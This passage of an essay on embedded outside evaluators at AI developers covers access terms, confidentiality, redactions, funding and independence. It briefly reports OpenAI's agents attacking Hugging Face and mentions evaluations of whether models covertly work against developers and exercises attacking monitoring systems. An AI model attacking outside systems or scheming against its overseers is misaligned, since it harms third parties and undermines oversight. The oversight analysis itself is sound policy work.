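| Access | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
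| Publication | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | METR's own findings, with narrow redactions that METR may publicly question | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo may explain |

The pilot at OpenAI came to 2 × 3 = 6 person-weeks. If Apollo's six people all work full-time for four months, or about 17 weeks, they will put in

6 × 17 = 102 person-weeks,

which is 17 times as much.

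### Judging a company or helping it change

Outside staff placed inside AI companies have far more contact with their hosts than many facilitation programmes offered. In the addiction trial, for example, coaches visited each clinic for one day. But the outside staff have a different job from the coaches. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators who would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes, meaning whether the models behave as their developers intend. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

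The job Amodei describes is an assessor's. An evaluator who discovered that company B had let its incident reviews lapse would report it. She might also help B's engineers revive them, but the job doesn't require it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that evaluators can "identify blind spots", while the company remains responsible for the safety of its models.

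Most of OpenAI's agreements have the same emphasis. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers, that models do not do so in demanding tests, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access and will look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed.

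Goodfire comes closest to helping. Its researchers study what happens inside a model and will help monitor and debug training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who are to use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That makes it a weak independent check, but OpenAI's engineers may well act sooner on a colleague's answer to their question than on a report. Even so, Goodfire is supplying a specialised technique and people who know how to use it, whereas a facilitator in a clinic would try to get the clinic's own staff to keep up the new routine after she left.

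Assessors can also give advice and ask what the company did with it. In 2025 METR made recommendations about OpenAI's safety experiments on its gpt-oss models, then published an account that included OpenAI's follow-up. This goes partway towards facilitation, although OpenAI's staff still had to make the changes themselves.

In September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for evaluators that have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. This is sensible, because an evaluator who had designed a company's review procedure would later be grading her own work. The nuclear industry's institute does both jobs, but it belongs to the whole industry. An AI developer that wants outsiders to do both may have to bring in two separate groups.

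### What an evaluator can carry between companies

METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which are all the members of the Frontier Model Forum except Microsoft. Few other outsiders have probably had access to so many developers. METR therefore seems well placed to spread good practice, but the companies give it access on the understanding that it will keep their information confidential, and its own rules are strict.

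METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what it produces, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" even among people who know what it is. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions. Staff may say in public that a company's published framework lacks a component METR recommends, but they must not use non-public information to comment on a company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team at Anthropic is walled off even from other METR staff, and that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies.

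Suppose an evaluator at company A admires how it reviews incidents, and a colleague of hers later goes to company B. The colleague may never have heard of A's procedure. Even if the same evaluator went to both companies, she couldn't tell B how A does it. Leaving out A's name, as the nuclear institute does when it passes on a lesson from one plant, works much less well with so few developers, because B can identify A if it knows she has worked at only one other company.

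METR's own methods can spread more easily because more people at METR have access to them and METR publishes much of this work. For example, METR tried the monitoring exercise at Anthropic and then, with Redwood, at OpenAI, where it has a preliminary agreement for another. The practice of letting an outsider attack the monitoring system thus spread from one developer to another, probably with METR's help. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons, since its pilot began about a week after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

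An evaluator who has seen a problem at one company will know where to look for it at another, and she can ask the second company's engineers about it without mentioning the first. The more strictly METR separates its teams, the less often this can happen.

Companies could relax confidentiality rules for safety procedures without giving up their secrets. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which of their unpublished evidence METR could make public, but had no editorial control. A company could similarly approve a description of a good procedure for METR to share with its other hosts. A company has less reason to withhold a description of how it reviews incidents than of how it trains models.

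### Imitation without evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive believes that practices spread well enough by another route, recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

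He does not name a practice or give figures, and becoming interested in a practice falls well short of adopting it. In early December, Mowshowitz welcomed the effect in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but pointed out that candidates may praise a practice to show Anthropic that they fit in, which would mislead its competitors about how much recruits care.

Embedded evaluation may have spread by imitation. Anthropic made its commitment on 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI signed its four agreements 65 days later. But in the meantime both companies had signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. As with safety frameworks, it is hard to separate imitation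 from political pressure.

The second essay proposes making embedded evaluators compulsory. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists them among five principles for legislation. Another principle would let government agencies or authorised third parties test models and block those that pose unacceptable risks. If such a law passed, a company would have a much stronger reason to act on what evaluators find, but also more reason to be careful about what it says in front of them.

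### What the public gets to read

Before they announced their agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to Reuters. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the same information can be both a company's crucial intellectual property and evidence about a model's risks.

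The pilot at OpenAI gave the company the most control. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted. The evaluators said they expected more openness in future. METR had better terms for its Hugging Face investigation, where it could state that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

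Even when outside reviewers can disclose that evidence was redacted, readers do not learn what it was. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently if they had seen it.

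Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot", and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. He also said that this review had begun well before the embedded evaluators arrived and was separate from them, so the new terms have not yet been tested in a comparable way.

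His argument is reasonable for research methods that speed up training, but it applies to few safety procedures. If Anthropic redacted only what could help competitors build more capable models faster, METR could publish almost everything about how the company reviews incidents.

Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction matters more for studying adoption, because conversations are often how an outsider learns that staff have quietly given up a practice. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that nobody does the reviews any more, she needs to find the empty review files or get OpenAI to confirm it before Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. METR had asked for private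 interviews with staff the day before its own placement became public, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports.

### Six people and a whole laboratory

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks the six will spend most of their time keeping up with documents while designing their own tests, and that something will go unreviewed. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and have decades of experience.

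Six full-time evaluators would need only a little over eight weeks to match the roughly 50 person-weeks that a large nuclear inspection team spends on site. But staff time alone is not enough to compare the two, because nuclear inspectors arrive knowing what they want to check, while evaluators of AI companies are still working that out.

How much a small team can find also depends on what it is looking for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 incident files and the evaluators read 60 of them, chosen at random. If the company skipped the review in 10% of cases, the chance that all 60 files look fine is

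0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.002,

so the evaluators will almost certainly notice. But if the company mishandled a single dangerous incident, the chance that its file is among the 60 is only 60 / 1,000 = 6%. Six people can therefore tell whether a company follows a routine, provided they can choose the files themselves. They are much less likely to catch the one lapse that leads to a disaster.

Anthropic plans to add more evaluators. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, among others. Anthropic is developing three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the second level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions. The third level is the employee-like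 access that METR has. Adding evaluators only at the first level would cover more topics but would not add many people who can see how the company works day to day.

### Choosing and paying the evaluators

The companies decide whom to let in, which worries people who want evaluators to be independent. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive losing a company's goodwill. But it could not do this work without the company's permission, and a company might not invite back an evaluator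 that has just published an embarrassing report.

The open letter tries to deal with this by calling for evaluators to be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and to keep their funding when they reach unflattering conclusions. Its signatories include people from METR, SecureBio and Transluce, who signed in a personal capacity. These signatories have an interest in better terms for evaluators, but the letter's conditions on conflicts of interest would also bind their own organisations.

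Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic is paying the consulting company to evaluate its models and test its safeguards. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Critics quoted in the French press compare the arrangement to conflicts of interest in accounting, where companies pay their own auditors, and argue that only state regulation would be enough. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it may not want to alarm them.

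Companies also worry that evaluators who work inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. METR's record gives them a little cause for concern. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR keeps a log of mistakes and near misses and reviews what went wrong, much as company A does with its training runs.

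### OpenAI's pledge and its agreements

Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, evaluators would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions. OpenAI's November agreements are narrower, giving assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

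Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements do not meet the pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Apollo Research had argued in a post of 1 October (listed alongside its *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026) that evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to check claims about whether models scheme against their developers. Its agreement covers four months, but OpenAI describes it as part of a first phase and a pilot, so longer placements may follow.

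OpenAI has not accepted that it is doing less than it promised, and it points to the results of the summer pilot. It said the findings had helped strengthen its safeguards and would shape future work with outside evaluators. If the fixes work, that is evidence of change at one company. A follow-up check by METR or Redwood would make the evidence stronger.

By December Mowshowitz was criticizing both companies more broadly. He wrote that they were doing good things but that neither was giving the employee-like access it had promised, because even a well-intentioned company has intellectual property to protect. Anthropic's terms partly support this criticism, since its own engineers presumably know the architecture of the models they are building. But an evaluator doesn't need to know how a company's models are built to check whether the company investigates its accidents.

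### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is the organisation most likely to offer developers practical help. Its best-practice plan of 12 October covers the new challenges facing frontier developers, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how the institute will develop those practices with industry. Because developers would help to work out the methods, the results could be more usable than general guidance.

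The institute already does more than write down methods. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, describes how its staff try to break through the safeguards on leading models and share the results with the developers. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix the problems and report back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he said. This resembles a facilitator's repeated visits, though the description comes from the institute's side and does not include how many problems the companies fixed.

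It also concerns safeguards, which the institute can test from its own offices. To help B with its incident reviews, somebody would have to sit with B's engineers, learn why they skip the write-up, and persuade the head of training to keep a run paused. The institute has about 100 employees. If it assigned 12 of them to this, it could send two to each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members. Those 12 would then have less time to test models, the work the institute is known for.

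A developer would also have to let them in, and the institute's access depends on voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The institute said in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to one of Anthropic's models. In October the minister responsible confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's, but conceded that no outcome is certain to be permanent when a country relies on someone else's technology. A facilitator needs months of regular contact, which is harder to plan when a government can interrupt it at any time.

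None of these arrangements yet gives an AI developer the kind of facilitator that helped clinics. A developer could hire one without waiting for the government or an evaluator. The facilitator would not need to publish anything, so there would be no argument over redactions. The fear of leaks would be harder to remove, because the people best able to help one developer review its incidents are likely to have learned how at another.
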